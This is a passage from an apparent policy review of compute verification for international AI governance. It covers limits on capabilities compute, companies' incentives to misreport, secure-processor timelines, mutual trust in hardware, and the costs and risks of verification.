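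Limiting the share of compute a company can use to improve capabilities would slow it only temporarily if its total compute kept growing. Reducing the share from 66% to 20% would cut the compute available for this work by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute tripled each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, the compute available for improving capabilities would return to its original level in about 13 months. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep reducing the share or also limit new chips.

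Classifying the work is also difficult. Dean and Larsen have no precise definition of research that improves capabilities, and they would count safety research as capabilities research if it also makes models more capable. That prevents companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work, but it could discourage useful safety research. The records would omit the text of conversations that the company had promised a customer not to keep, so auditors would know less about some jobs than others.

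Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to misreport. Their estimate, which isn't based on a trial, is that additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

A 6% error is small for a rule about how a company divides its compute, but large for a ban on big training runs. Six per cent of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025 is around 71,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. That is 2.5 times California's threshold and 250 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Compute reallocation could therefore help slow the known leaders, but not replace checks on individual training runs.

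### What is ready and what it would cost

The methods that rely on people and physical access are the most ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. For example, engineers still have to design tamper-proof enclosures and work out how to prove that a recorded computation is genuine.

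Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace much of the existing stock. Ansari cites a less optimistic estimate of five and a half to eight years in total. Chips that can run models but cannot practically train them would take at least two years to develop, and Scher and Thiergart are not sure they are possible. A determined state might also find a new training method that works on them.

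Trust in the equipment could be a bigger obstacle than its price. If the United States and China both used a data centre to repeat calculations, each would worry that the other had built hidden weaknesses into the chips. The only designs that both can examine are for much slower processors. Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of joint work to build machines that both sides trust, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough.

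Research on these problems is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The programme included repeated calculations, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics so that its conclusions do not depend on favourable developments.

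Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and give too much power to whoever controls it. They would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use of the equipment to shut chips down. Keeping verification limited to large-scale computing becomes harder as dangerous training needs fewer chips, because a rule that covers only uses of thousands of chips will eventually miss that training.

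Governments can influence how quickly that happens. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering universities and small companies tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres, or giving them cheap access to shared ones so they don't need their own. This would reduce the number of sites to inspect without taking computing power away from anyone. They also consider tighter export controls, which would keep chips in fewer countries but might encourage China to expand its own production. They advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where a government would be least willing to admit inspectors.
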